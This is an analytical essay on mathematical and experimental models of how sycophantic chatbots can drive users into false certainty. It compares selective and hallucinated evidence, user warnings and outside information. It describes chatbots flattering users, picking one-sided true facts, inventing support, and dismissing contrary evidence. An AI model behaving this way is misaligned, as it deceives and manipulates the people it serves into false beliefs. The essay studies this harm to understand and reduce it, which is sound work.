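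The economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) found a similar tipping point in *First Impressions Matter*. They modelled a person who receives honest evidence about two hypotheses but sometimes misreads it. When evidence contradicts the hypothesis she currently favours, there is a fixed probability that she unknowingly takes it as support. They showed that if this bias is strong enough, she may become nearly certain of the false hypothesis even with an unlimited supply of evidence.

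If each piece of evidence is right 60% of the time, as in the chatbot model, a person who favours the false hypothesis will drift further towards it once she misreads more than one in six of the contrary pieces as support. The chatbot model has the same threshold because, at near-certainty, the tally is the same whether the chatbot or the user turns contrary evidence into support. There is experimental evidence that people misread evidence this way. Rabin and Schrag describe a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged research on whether it deters crime, and each group reported holding its original view more strongly afterwards. A user with this bias could spiral even while talking to an impartial chatbot.

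Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a threshold by a different route. They treat belief as a continuous quantity, the logarithm of the odds, written H (which in their paper is the user's belief and not the fact itself). Two forces act on it. The user's own reasoning pulls her back towards a resting belief, and feedback from the chatbot pushes her further in the direction she already leans. In the simplest case, where she has no built-in preference for either view,

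rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H)

Here r measures how strongly her belief tends to return to 50%. The feedback strength, a, is how much the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she likes being flattered. For small values of H, sinh(H) is close to H, but it then grows much faster. If a is below 2r, her belief settles back at 50%. If a is above 2r, 50% becomes unstable, and even the slightest lean moves her to one of two stable beliefs on opposite sides of 50%.

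In both models, feedback must pass a threshold before a false belief can sustain itself, but the models differ in how certain the user then becomes. In the model with feedback strength a, the threshold is a = 1 when r = 0.5, and doubling the feedback to a = 2 gives stable beliefs of about 10% and 90%. Holding someone at 99% would take a feedback strength of nearly 11, because the pull back to the middle grows rapidly with certainty. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a contrary fact divides the odds by 1.5 however sure the user is, so once past the tipping point she can approach complete certainty. The threshold is therefore a more robust prediction than the 99%, which depends on how strongly people resist becoming certain.

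*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction instead of staying fixed. This second feedback loop speeds up the spiral. The paper's own model places many users in a social network where they influence one another as well as talking to a chatbot. Without intervention, the simulated population stays deluded, but a few well-connected people who learn the truth can correct the others' false beliefs.

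### Random errors and errors in one direction

The random hallucinator supports the false claim in half of its invented replies, whatever the user thinks. Its overall chance of supporting the false claim is 0.4(1 − π) + 0.5π, or 0.4 + 0.1π. The random errors weaken the evidence, but this chance stays below one half whenever π is below 1, so the user still drifts towards the truth, if slowly.

But the random hallucinator differs from the sycophant in two ways. Its errors do not depend on the user's opinion, and they point both ways within a single conversation, so many of them cancel. A third chatbot can show which difference matters. It is impartial with probability 1 − π and otherwise always supports the false claim. It might have been trained on text that is consistently wrong about one topic. Its answers do not depend on the user's opinion, so it is not sycophantic. Its chance of supporting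 the false claim is 0.4(1 − π) + π, or 0.4 + 0.6π, which is above one half whenever π is above 1/6. Above that rate, it pushes every user towards the false claim, including those who began by doubting it.

The table gives approximate rates of catastrophic spirals within 100 rounds, calculated from the published parameters for a naive user who starts at 50%.

| π | Tipping point with the sycophant | Sycophant | Errs at random | Always errs towards the false claim |
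|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | None | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 5% | Over 99% |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 44% | 14% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 23% | 100% |

The sycophant misleads more users than the random hallucinator in every row below the first, as Chandra and colleagues found. But a chatbot whose errors always favour the false claim misleads even more users than the sycophant. This follows from the formulas, because the sycophant supports the false claim only when the user voices it, while the one-directional chatbot can support it whatever the user says.

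The one-directional chatbot may be an unfair comparison, because its errors always favour the false claim, while the sycophant's often favour the true one. A closer match is a stubborn chatbot that picks one of the two claims by coin toss before each conversation and directs all its errors towards it. Across many conversations its errors favour neither claim, but within each conversation they accumulate. At π = 0.5 it would mislead about 50% of users, compared with 31% for the sycophant and 5% for the random hallucinator. At π = 1 it would mislead exactly as many as the sycophant. The damage comes from errors that keep favouring the same claim throughout a conversation. Sycophancy is one way to produce such errors, because the sycophant's errors favour whichever claim the user believes.

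Unlike the stubborn chatbot, the sycophant mainly deludes users who already lean towards the false claim. With π = 0.5 again, it would push a user who starts out 77% sure of the false claim past 99% in about 78% of conversations, and a user who starts at 23% in about 4%. With the stubborn chatbot, the figure would be about 50% for both, because its coin flip doesn't depend on what they think. An experiment could look for this pattern by recording people's beliefs beforehand and checking whether those who become certain of a false claim already leaned towards it. The experiment would still need the impartial chatbot, because people who start at 77% are closer to certainty whichever chatbot they use.

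In this model, a chatbot whose errors follow the user's opinion produces far more false confidence than one whose errors are random. This comparison does not rule out that errors with some other pattern could do as much harm.

The advantage of the sycophant over the random hallucinator at high π also depends on when the conversation stops. At π = 1 the random hallucinator's replies are coin tosses, and a running tally of coin tosses eventually reaches any level. Given unlimited time, all of its users would at some point pass 99% confidence in the false claim, compared with half of the sycophant's users. At π = 0.9 the unlimited figures are 62% for the random hallucinator and 47% for the sycophant. These figures include users who pass 99% only temporarily. At π = 0.9 the random hallucinator's users would all eventually return to the truth, but most of the sycophant's would not. Measuring what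 users believe at the end of a long conversation would therefore separate the two chatbots better than counting everyone who ever passed 99%.

Experiments with people confirm that arguing only one side of a question can raise belief in false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, regardless of what the participant thought. In the first of four studies, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories across the studies as false.

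False statements accounted for much of the rise in belief. In this first study, 26.5% of the chatbot's checkable claims were clearly false when it argued for a theory. In a later study with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the share of clearly false claims to 5.9% and the rise in belief to 4.6 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

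These changes are much smaller than a catastrophic spiral, and the chatbot was trying to persuade, which the model's chatbots never do. The treatment also involved some agreement, since participants already found the theories partly credible. They rated the chatbot that argued for the theories as more collaborative than the one that argued against them. But the experimenters had chosen in advance which side the chatbot would argue, and it would have argued the same side to a sceptic.

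A user can apply a version of this distinction to a chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several conversations nearly undecided, leaning slightly one way or the other in each, and checking whether the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence. A sycophantic chatbot would tend to supply evidence for whichever side the user leaned toward. A chatbot that always errs in one direction would support the same claim in every conversation, while one that hallucinates at random would contradict itself in ways unrelated to the user's leaning.

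## Truthful chatbots and warned users

In the simulations so far, the sycophantic chatbot could make things up, and the user did not know that it was sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues changed each condition separately and then both together. If false statements caused all the harm, a sycophantic chatbot that could say only true things would be as harmless as an impartial one. A warning would be enough to protect the user if the harm came entirely from her not knowing about the sycophancy.

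### A sycophant that says only true things

The factual sycophant looks up two facts, as before, and reports whichever better supports the opinion the user has voiced. If she doubts the flu shot and only one of the two headlines is alarming, it reports that one. If both are reassuring, it has to report a reassuring one, whereas the hallucinating sycophant would invent something alarming. Chandra and colleagues compare it to a chatbot that retrieves documents and cites its sources but is still trained to win users' approval.

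Comparing this chatbot with the impartial one gives the controlled direct effect of sycophancy when neither chatbot says anything false. The simulated user ignores praise, so this effect can come only from the choice of facts she is told.

With the truthful chatbot, catastrophic spirals still became more common as π rose, and the increase was significant even at π = 0.1. They were rarer overall than with either of the hallucinating chatbots. There was some reason to expect no effect, since the user hears a hundred true reports over a hundred rounds and the chatbot can choose only between two randomly drawn facts each time.

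Selection works because a chatbot with several facts to choose from is more likely to find a misleading one. Each fact has a 60% chance of counting against the false claim, so all k facts count against it with probability 0.6^k. Therefore,

chance that at least one fact supports the false claim = 1 − 0.6^k

With one fact, this is 40%, the same as for the impartial chatbot. With two it is 64%, and with five it is 92%.

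A user who is nearly certain of the false claim voices it in almost every round. Her chance of hearing it supported is then

0.4(1 − π) + π(1 − 0.6^k)

Her false belief sustains itself if this chance is above one half, which happens when π is above 0.1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.6^k).

| Facts to choose from | Chance that at least one supports the false claim | π above which a false belief sustains itself |
|---|---|---|
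| 1 | 40% | None |
| 2 | 64% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.17 |
| Any number, if the chatbot can also invent them | 100% | 0.17 |

With ten facts, a truthful sycophant is almost as dangerous to a convinced user as one that makes things up. Chandra and colleagues set k, the number of facts, at 2 for convenience, which makes truthfulness look more protective than it would be on a subject with plenty of facts on both sides. The next table gives approximate rates of catastrophic spirals within 100 rounds, calculated for a naive user who starts at 50%. With an impartial chatbot, the rate is 0.7%.

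| π | Factual sycophant, two facts | Factual sycophant, five facts | Hallucinating sycophant | Random hallucinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| 1 | 15% | 40% | 50% | 23% |

At π = 0.5, stopping the sycophant from inventing facts would remove about 80% of its excess spirals with two facts to choose from, but only about a quarter with five. With five facts, a chatbot that never says anything false misleads far more users than one that makes up half its replies at random. In this model, then, a chatbot can cause false confidence without saying anything false, and one-sided true statements can do more harm than false ones.

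The naive user mistakenly treats a selected fact as a random one. Suppose she voices the false claim and the chatbot always selects from two facts. It finds a supporting fact 64% of the time, compared with 84% if the claim were true. A supportive reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.31, but she updates as if it were 1.5.

She also underreacts to disagreement. The chatbot contradicts her only when both facts are against her, which is 2.25 times as likely if her claim is false as if it is true. She should therefore divide her odds by 2.25, but she again uses 1.5. With five facts, agreement should multiply her odds by only 1.07, while a contradiction should divide them by 7.6.

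Ghosh and colleagues also find the truthful sycophant harder to counter than the hallucinating one. In an extension of their continuous model, the user gives some weight to the sources that the chatbot cites. Making a hallucinating chatbot use highly trusted sources can correct her belief. But a truthful sycophant chooses evidence that matches her current belief, so the feedback gets stronger as she gives the sources more weight. They model an informed user as someone flattery does not influence, but even she would still be exposed to feedback from the selected evidence.

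They advise users to verify that the sources are authentic. That would catch an invented study, but everything the factual sycophant reports is authentic. The user would need to look for the facts it left out. Batista and Griffiths tested how selective evidence affects people, using only true evidence.

### A user who knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a better understanding of the chatbot. They built her in four levels, each of which reasons about the level below:

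| Level | Who | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impartial chatbot | None: it reports a random true fact |
| 1 | Naive user | The chatbot is at level 0 |
| 2 | Sycophantic chatbot | The user is at level 1 |
| 3 | Informed user | The chatbot is at level 2, with an unknown π |

The informed user knows exactly how the chatbot produces a sycophantic reply, including that it may make things up. She doesn't know how often such replies occur, so she has to estimate that rate, π, together with H. She starts by giving the false claim a probability of 50% and treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she calculates how probable that reply to her last message was under each combination of H and π, and shifts her belief towards the combinations that made it more probable.

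This strongly protects her from being swayed by agreement. Suppose she voices the false claim twelve times and a chatbot that may hallucinate supports it every time. A naive user would then be 99.2% sure of the claim, while the informed user would be only 60% sure, and her estimate of π would have risen from 50% to about 85%. Further agreement could not take her above 60%, because a sycophantic chatbot would agree whether or not the claim was true.

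Replies that contradict her can mislead her more than replies that agree with her. Suppose all twelve replies again support the false claim, but she had voiced the true claim before four of them. Her belief in the false claim then reaches 96%. A sycophantic reply would have agreed with her, so the four that contradicted her must have been impartial, and she gives them full weight. They also lower her estimate of π, which makes the eight agreeing replies more credible. She becomes certain of something false only if the chatbot is impartial often enough to earn her trust and its impartial replies mislead her by chance.

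On average, the simulated users learned how sycophantic their chatbot was. Those who inferred a high π discounted what it said and stayed near 50%, while those who inferred a low π moved towards the truth. A minority still spiralled catastrophically. Such spirals were much rarer than among naive users at every π, but significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot for π from 0.1 to 0.5, even though 0.5 was the average of what users had initially expected.

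The rate declined from π = 0.6 onward. Chandra and colleagues explain that users quickly notice such frequent sycophancy and become sceptical. Based on the calculation above, another reason may be that a highly sycophantic chatbot seldom contradicts the user, so it rarely gives her the kind of reply that could make her certain.

The random hallucinator generally caused fewer spirals than the sycophant among informed users too, but not when π was 0.8 or higher. Users can easily notice frequent sycophancy because the replies follow their own messages. Random errors have no such pattern, and when they are frequent, the chatbot gives too few accurate reports to expose them.

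When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the informed user was still safer than the naive one, but spirals were significantly more frequent than at baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. For informed users, the factual sycophant caused more spirals than the hallucinating chatbots. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts leaves weaker statistical evidence than making facts up, so the user takes longer to detect it.

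Detection is probably only part of the explanation. Even a user who has detected the selection should give some weight to a true fact. If the chatbot chooses from two facts and supports her false claim twelve times in a row, her confidence in it reaches 97%, compared with 60% if the chatbot may be making facts up. Sixteen agreeing replies would take her past 99%.

A truthful sycophantic chatbot is more useful to a warned user because it still gives her information about the claim. That information usually leads her to the truth but occasionally misleads her. A fully sycophantic chatbot that invents whatever it needs can teach her nothing about the claim, so it can't make her certain of a falsehood either. The truthful chatbot's higher rate of spirals therefore doesn't show that truthfulness leaves warned users worse off overall.

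Real warnings give people much less information than the informed user has. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Depending on the condition, the banner above the chat had no label, a note that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with users who were wrong, or that warning plus a statement about harm to relationships and well-being.

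The note that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not affect, or that people accept a general warning but doubt it applies to them.

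The study's title slightly overstates its findings. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest. For people's sense of being in the right, the confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 with the sycophancy warning and 0.20 with the stronger version, so a modest benefit remains possible. Everyone also discussed a personal dispute with the same sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment tests the effect of the warning rather than of sycophancy, and it doesn't measure confidence in a claim known to be false.

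Current regulation requires even less than these explicit warnings. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of interactive systems to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but this duty does not cover how a system selects its replies, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing. Of the labels tested in the experiment, the one that made this kind of disclosure had no effect.

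### How ideal is the "ideal Bayesian"?

The naive user, who produces the paper's most dramatic results, wrongly takes the chatbot to be impartial. But the paper's title says that chatbots cause delusional spirals "even in ideal Bayesians", and some readers have taken the phrase to mean someone with no weaknesses. The naive user does not fit the description in a United Nations University article, *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, of the simulated user as the most rigorous thinker conceivable, who should by definition be immune to manipulation.

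Economists call such a person a misspecified Bayesian. *Misspecified Bayesianism*, a working paper from Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, examines which patterns of belief Bayes' rule can produce when a person's model of her evidence may be wrong. It finds that almost any sequence of beliefs is consistent with flawless updating on a mistaken model, provided the question has a limited set of answers and she has ruled none of them out in advance. It is therefore not very surprising in itself that a Bayesian with the wrong model becomes deluded.

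A user who knows that a truthful chatbot always chooses between two facts to suit her can correct for the selection. She would give agreement its proper likelihood ratio of 1.31 and contradiction 2.25. Measured by the average change in her log odds, she would then move towards the truth slightly faster than with an impartial chatbot, because each reply gives her information about both facts. Selection therefore does her no harm on average, whereas it misleads the naive user because she believes the chatbot isn't selecting.

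There is also a mathematical limit on how often a user with the right model can become certain of something false. It generalises the argument that capped spirals with an impartial chatbot at 0.8%. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user starts at even odds. Each possible reply multiplies her odds on the false claim by its likelihood ratio:

P(reply if dangerous) ÷ P(reply if safe)

Since vaccines are in fact safe, each reply occurs with probability P(reply if safe), provided her model is right. To find the average multiplier, weight each ratio by that probability and add up over all possible replies:

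sum of P(reply if safe) × [P(reply if dangerous) ÷ P(reply if safe)] = sum of P(reply if dangerous) = 1

The average odds therefore stay at 1 from round to round. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves the same property for a statistician who compares two hypotheses.

As with the impartial chatbot, the average would exceed 1 if too many users reached high odds. A belief of 99% means odds of 99, so at most 1/99 of users, or about 1.01%, can ever reach it. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work by Jean Ville in 1939. The limit holds for any length of conversation and any rule the chatbot uses to choose its replies, as long as the user knows that rule. The true share is usually lower. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that a guarantee covering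 every possible stopping time can considerably overstate how often a process crosses a threshold.

The informed user does not quite meet the condition, because she doesn't know π. Her probability for a reply is an average over the values of π she considers possible. The limit therefore applies on average over her prior (here, chatbots whose sycophancy rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1), and she may exceed it with a particular chatbot. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) makes the same qualification about experiments, where the average rate of one kind of error can stay within a limit while the rate for effects of a particular size exceeds it.

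The simulations are consistent with the 1.01% limit. According to PPC Land, the axis in the paper's chart ends at 1.5% for informed users and 60% for naive users, so every rate for informed users was below 1.5%. Some of these rates may have exceeded 1.01% at particular values of π, but their average over the user's prior cannot, apart from random variation in the simulations. A naive user with a fully sycophantic chatbot is misled 50% of the time, about fifty times the limit for a user with the right model.

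Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal Bayesian models as a theoretical upper bound on how well people can resist sycophantic chatbots. That is reasonable for the informed user but not for the naive user, since their simulations show that knowing about sycophancy makes a user much safer. No published critique of the paper appears to have raised this point.

The authors have a fair defence. They call the first user naive and state what she gets wrong. They wanted to show that false confidence does not require laziness, wishful thinking or bad logic, and giving her one mistaken assumption about the chatbot only slightly weakens that argument. Many people may well make the same assumption. But the large effects in the paper are then limited to people who do not allow for sycophancy. The claim that sycophancy harms even those who understand it rests on differences of about a percentage point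 or less.

### Why a rational user can still cross the line

To explain how sycophancy can affect someone who knows the chatbot's strategy, Chandra and colleagues compare it to an example from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a rational judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, the judge knows how the investigation was designed, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

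The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose that, of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of those implicated are innocent. She is indifferent between convicting and acquitting when the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

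Her average belief is still 30%, because she is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40. Bayes' rule fixes this average but not how her beliefs spread around it. The prosecutor gains by raising her belief just to the threshold in as many cases as possible. The largest share of cases in which he can do this is the starting probability divided by the threshold, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

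The same formula gives the limit for the chatbot user. She starts at 50% and the threshold is 99%, so at most 0.5 ÷ 0.99, or 50.5%, of conversations can end with her that certain. If half of the claims she considers are true and she becomes certain of every true one, at most about 0.5% of conversations can end with her certain of a false claim. That is 1 in 99 of the conversations about false claims, the limit that Ville's inequality gives.

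The limit is strict only because the threshold is so high. A belief of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so among users who start at even odds on a false claim, up to one in nine could reach it. Up to one in three could reach 75%. Knowing how the chatbot works therefore gives much less protection to people who act on a suspicion rather than a certainty.

A user who crosses a threshold is also not necessarily worse off for having listened. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) finds the same in a model of an emotional support chatbot that benefits when people engage with it. The chatbot increases engagement by sometimes misleading a user who would otherwise stay away, but this does not reduce the user's expected payoff. In these models, listening causes harm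 in some cases, such as those of the 30 innocent people the judge convicts, but gains in other cases offset it.

The prosecutor differs from the sycophantic chatbot in other ways. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it, whereas the factual sycophant withholds facts and the hallucinating one replaces them. This difference would not matter if the informed user knew the chatbot's rule and its exact π, because she could then treat the whole rule as a kind of investigation, but she doesn't know π. The sycophant also has no threshold to reach, because it only supports whatever she said last. The prosecutor example proves that full knowledge of a strategy does not rule out persuasion, but the evidence that sycophancy pushes more of the informed users past 99% comes from the simulations.

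Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their two remedies can reduce the rate of spirals to slightly above the impartial baseline. They argue that small rates still matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. The arithmetic is right, but 0.1% is not an estimate of how many people spiral. That share cannot be estimated from the simulations, whose rates apply to a user who starts at even odds and discusses a single claim for a hundred rounds.

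Even with an impartial chatbot, 0.7% of such users end up certain of the false claim. For a user who knows the exact value of π, Ville's inequality implies that sycophancy can add at most about 0.3 percentage points to that figure. For a naive user whose chatbot selects from five true facts half the time, sycophancy adds about 23 points.

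## Which modelling assumptions the result depends on

The 23-percentage-point figure depends on how Chandra and colleagues modelled the conversation. They had to decide how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, whether the user hears from anyone else, how she reacts to praise and how often real chatbots are sycophantic. Other researchers have made different choices, some of which weaken the spiral or stop it.

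### How the chatbot chooses its replies

In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a sycophantic reply is always the one that most supports the user's opinion. Batista and Griffiths proposed a milder rule the same month, February 2026. Their chatbot produces the kind of evidence the user would see if her hypothesis were true, so its replies still follow her opinion but sometimes contradict it. In the vaccine example, a user who calls vaccines dangerous hears an alarming headline 60% of the time and a reassuring one 40% of the time, because those are the proportions to expect if vaccines really were dangerous. The proportions swap if she calls them safe.

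This rule is the reason why average belief across users never changes in their model. Let q be the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous, and let r be any reply the chatbot might give. She voices the false claim with probability q, so

chance of reply r = q × P(r if dangerous) + (1 − q) × P(r if safe)

She takes the reply for ordinary evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

new belief = q × P(r if dangerous) ÷ [q × P(r if dangerous) + (1 − q) × P(r if safe)]

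The bottom of this fraction equals the chance of reply r. To find the average new belief, multiply the belief after each reply by the chance of that reply and add up the results. The matching terms cancel:

average new belief = sum of q × P(r if dangerous) = q

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1.

For example, a user who is 30% sure that vaccines are dangerous hears an alarming headline 46% of the time (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4). An alarming headline raises her belief to 39.1%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 22.2%. The weighted average (0.46 × 39.1 + 0.54 × 22.2) is 30%, the same as her starting belief.

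Users' average confidence in the false claim stays at 30% however long the conversations last, but every reply changes each user's confidence, and over time almost all users end up close to 0% or 100%. For the average to remain at 30%, about 30% of users must become nearly certain of the false claim and about 70% nearly certain of the truth. With an impartial chatbot, almost all users would eventually learn the truth, so sycophancy accounts for nearly all of this false certainty.

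Batista and Griffiths describe each user as growing more certain of the hypothesis she first voiced, but this is guaranteed only if she keeps voicing it. Their proof assumes that she draws a new opinion from her current belief each round, in which case she may switch to another hypothesis. The 30% figure is the same under both assumptions, because any given sequence of replies has the same probability under each.

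The table compares the two sycophantic rules with an impartial chatbot. It gives the approximate share of naive users who would end up certain of the false claim if the conversation never stopped. The calculations use the same strength of evidence throughout and assume that the sycophantic chatbot is sycophantic in every reply.

| Initial belief in the false claim | Impartial | Evidence as if the user were right | Most supportive reply |
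|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 0% | 70% | 91% |

A chatbot that chooses the most supportive reply strengthens whatever leaning the user starts with, so it leads most users who doubt the false claim to the truth. The milder rule deludes fewer of the users who already believe the claim, but more than three times as many of those who start out 30% confident in it. The two rules therefore imply that different users are most at risk, which researchers could test by recording people's beliefs before they talk to the chatbot.

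The milder rule also builds false confidence more slowly. One step here means a change that multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5. Someone already convinced of the false claim moves one step further per round if the chatbot always supports her, but only a fifth of a step on average if it supplies evidence as though she were right. Even so, about 44% of users who start at 50% confidence would pass 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds under the milder rule, compared with 50% under the stronger one.

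Both models assume that the user voices each view in proportion to her belief in it. If she always voiced the view she found more likely, a user who starts with 30% belief in the false claim would first say that vaccines are safe. Under the milder rule, about 18% of such users would still become certain of the false claim, because contrary evidence sometimes pushes them past 50%, but none would under the stronger rule.

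The milder chatbot is also harder to detect. A user who is 90% sure of the false claim and thinks the chatbot is impartial expects 58% of its reports to support the claim. Under the milder rule exactly 58% do, compared with 90% under the stronger rule. She could detect the stronger kind of sycophancy by counting the supporting reports, but to detect the milder kind she would have to voice different opinions and check whether the reports changed with them.

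### Evidence from outside the conversation

The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. A real user may also read a newspaper or talk to a doctor, and a modest amount of independent evidence can reverse the spiral.

When a user who is almost certain of the false claim talks to a factual sycophant that always chooses from two facts, the sycophant finds a fact that supports her 64% of the time and has to contradict her 36% of the time. On average, she moves 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 steps towards the falsehood per round. If she also comes across one randomly chosen true fact per round from another source, that fact supports the false claim 40% of the time and counts against it 60% of the time. This pulls her back by 0.20 steps on average, so she drifts towards the falsehood by only 0.08 steps per round. Two outside facts per round pull her back by 0.40 steps, so she moves 0.12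 steps towards the truth. At that rate, a user who is just over 99% sure of the false claim would return to 50% in fewer than 100 rounds on average.

Outside facts also make it harder for a spiral to start. With this chatbot as her only source, a user tends to drift towards the false claim once she is about 71% sure of it. One outside fact per round raises that threshold to about 92%, and with two per round she doesn't tend to drift towards the claim however sure of it she is.

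The amount of evidence needed depends heavily on the chatbot:

| Chatbot | Steps per round towards the falsehood, for a convinced user | Outside facts per round that would cancel them |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, two facts, π = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Factual, two facts, π = 1 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Factual, five facts, π = 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Hallucinating, π = 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Factual, five facts, π = 1 | 0.84 | 4.2 |
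| Hallucinating, π = 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

In the first row, one independent fact every five rounds is enough. Chandra and colleagues therefore modelled something close to a worst case by leaving out other sources, at least for truthful chatbots. Their comparison between chatbots still holds, because the user has no other source in any condition. But the model may greatly overestimate the rates of catastrophic spirals among people who also get information elsewhere.

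These calculations assume that the outside facts are a fair sample, which they may not be. Batista and Griffiths point to research showing that people often search for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" rather than for caffeine's effects in general, and neither notice nor correct for the slant. If a search returns two facts and the user reads only the one she likes, the search has the same effect as a factual sycophant and pushes her 0.28 steps the wrong way. The calculations also assume that she gives outside facts as much weight as the chatbot's. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes dismissed contrary evidence that users brought back to them.

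The continuous model by Ghosh and colleagues includes a term for evidence, which pushes belief towards the truth with a strength equal to the reliability of the sources multiplied by the weight the user gives them. With their symmetric settings and a feedback strength of 2, a deluded user settles at about 90% confidence in the false claim. A push of 0.5 lowers this only to about 87%, but once the push exceeds about 0.9, the false belief cannot persist and she switches to believing the truth. With a feedback strength of 1.5, a push of about 0.33 is enough. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, each contrary fact divides the user's odds on the false claim by the same factor.

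The difference between these predictions matters for helping a deluded person. If Ghosh and colleagues are right, a friend who presents good evidence and sees almost no change may be close to changing the person's mind. Neither model's account of how a deluded person responds to evidence is based on observations of deluded people.

A user can also pass a false belief on to other people. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extends the model by Chandra and colleagues by adding a listener, who talks to the user after the user has talked to the chatbot. The user sincerely reports evidence that fits her own beliefs, and the listener treats her as an honest source. Ten rounds of talking to a naive user who had used a fully sycophantic chatbot changed the listener's belief by about 10%. Restricting the chatbot to true statements cut the effect on listeners by roughly 85%. But informed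 users, who almost never became deluded, still passed on 85 to 95% as much distortion as naive users.

Konigsberg suggests that informed users sound moderate, so their friends don't think to push back. The model can't test this explanation because the simulated listener never pushes back against anyone. Another explanation is that Konigsberg measures distortion as the gap between the listener's final belief and what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user learns little from a very sycophantic chatbot, so her belief stays near 50% and she has less accurate information to pass on. This creates a gap even if she hasn't misled the listener. Much of what Konigsberg calls contagion from informed users may therefore be missing knowledge rather than false belief.

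The listener in this model also never corrects the user. In the network model by Ghosh and colleagues, a few well-connected "teachers" correct others, but the model's assumptions partly guarantee that this works. The teachers ignore everyone else and grow more certain of the truth at a constant rate, without limit. Their influence on the people around them grows with their certainty, so the population must eventually follow. The model can estimate how long this takes under these assumptions, but it can't show whether real friends and experts would succeed.

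Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that a few teachers who learn quickly work better than many who learn slowly, if both cost the same. In their formula, this holds only if the teachers start out more deluded than the population is on average at the tipping point. If they start out less deluded than that, having more teachers works better.

### Users who like flattery and chatbots that adapt to them

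The model by Chandra and colleagues leaves out praise. In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, the user's liking for praise is one of the two factors in the feedback strength, so a user who is indifferent to praise gets no feedback from it. She can still spiral in the first model, because there the evidence alone misleads her.

The two models therefore imply different remedies. Removing flattery while leaving the facts unchanged would do nothing in the model by Chandra and colleagues, but it would weaken the feedback in the other model. Giving the user a fairer selection of facts would stop the spiral in the model by Chandra and colleagues, but in the other model it would have to overcome whatever feedback the flattery still produced.

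Ghosh and colleagues also allow the user to have a built-in leaning, and in their model a fairly small leaning towards reality protects her considerably. One number sets her tendency to slip into the false belief and another sets her tendency to recover from it. When both are 0.5, the threshold for the feedback strength is 1, as in the symmetric case. If they are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, she would settle at 40% confidence in the false claim without a chatbot, and a stable false belief requires a feedback strength of about 1.7. At a strength of 2, she would settle at about 84% confidence, but only if she started out at least 61% sure of the false claim.

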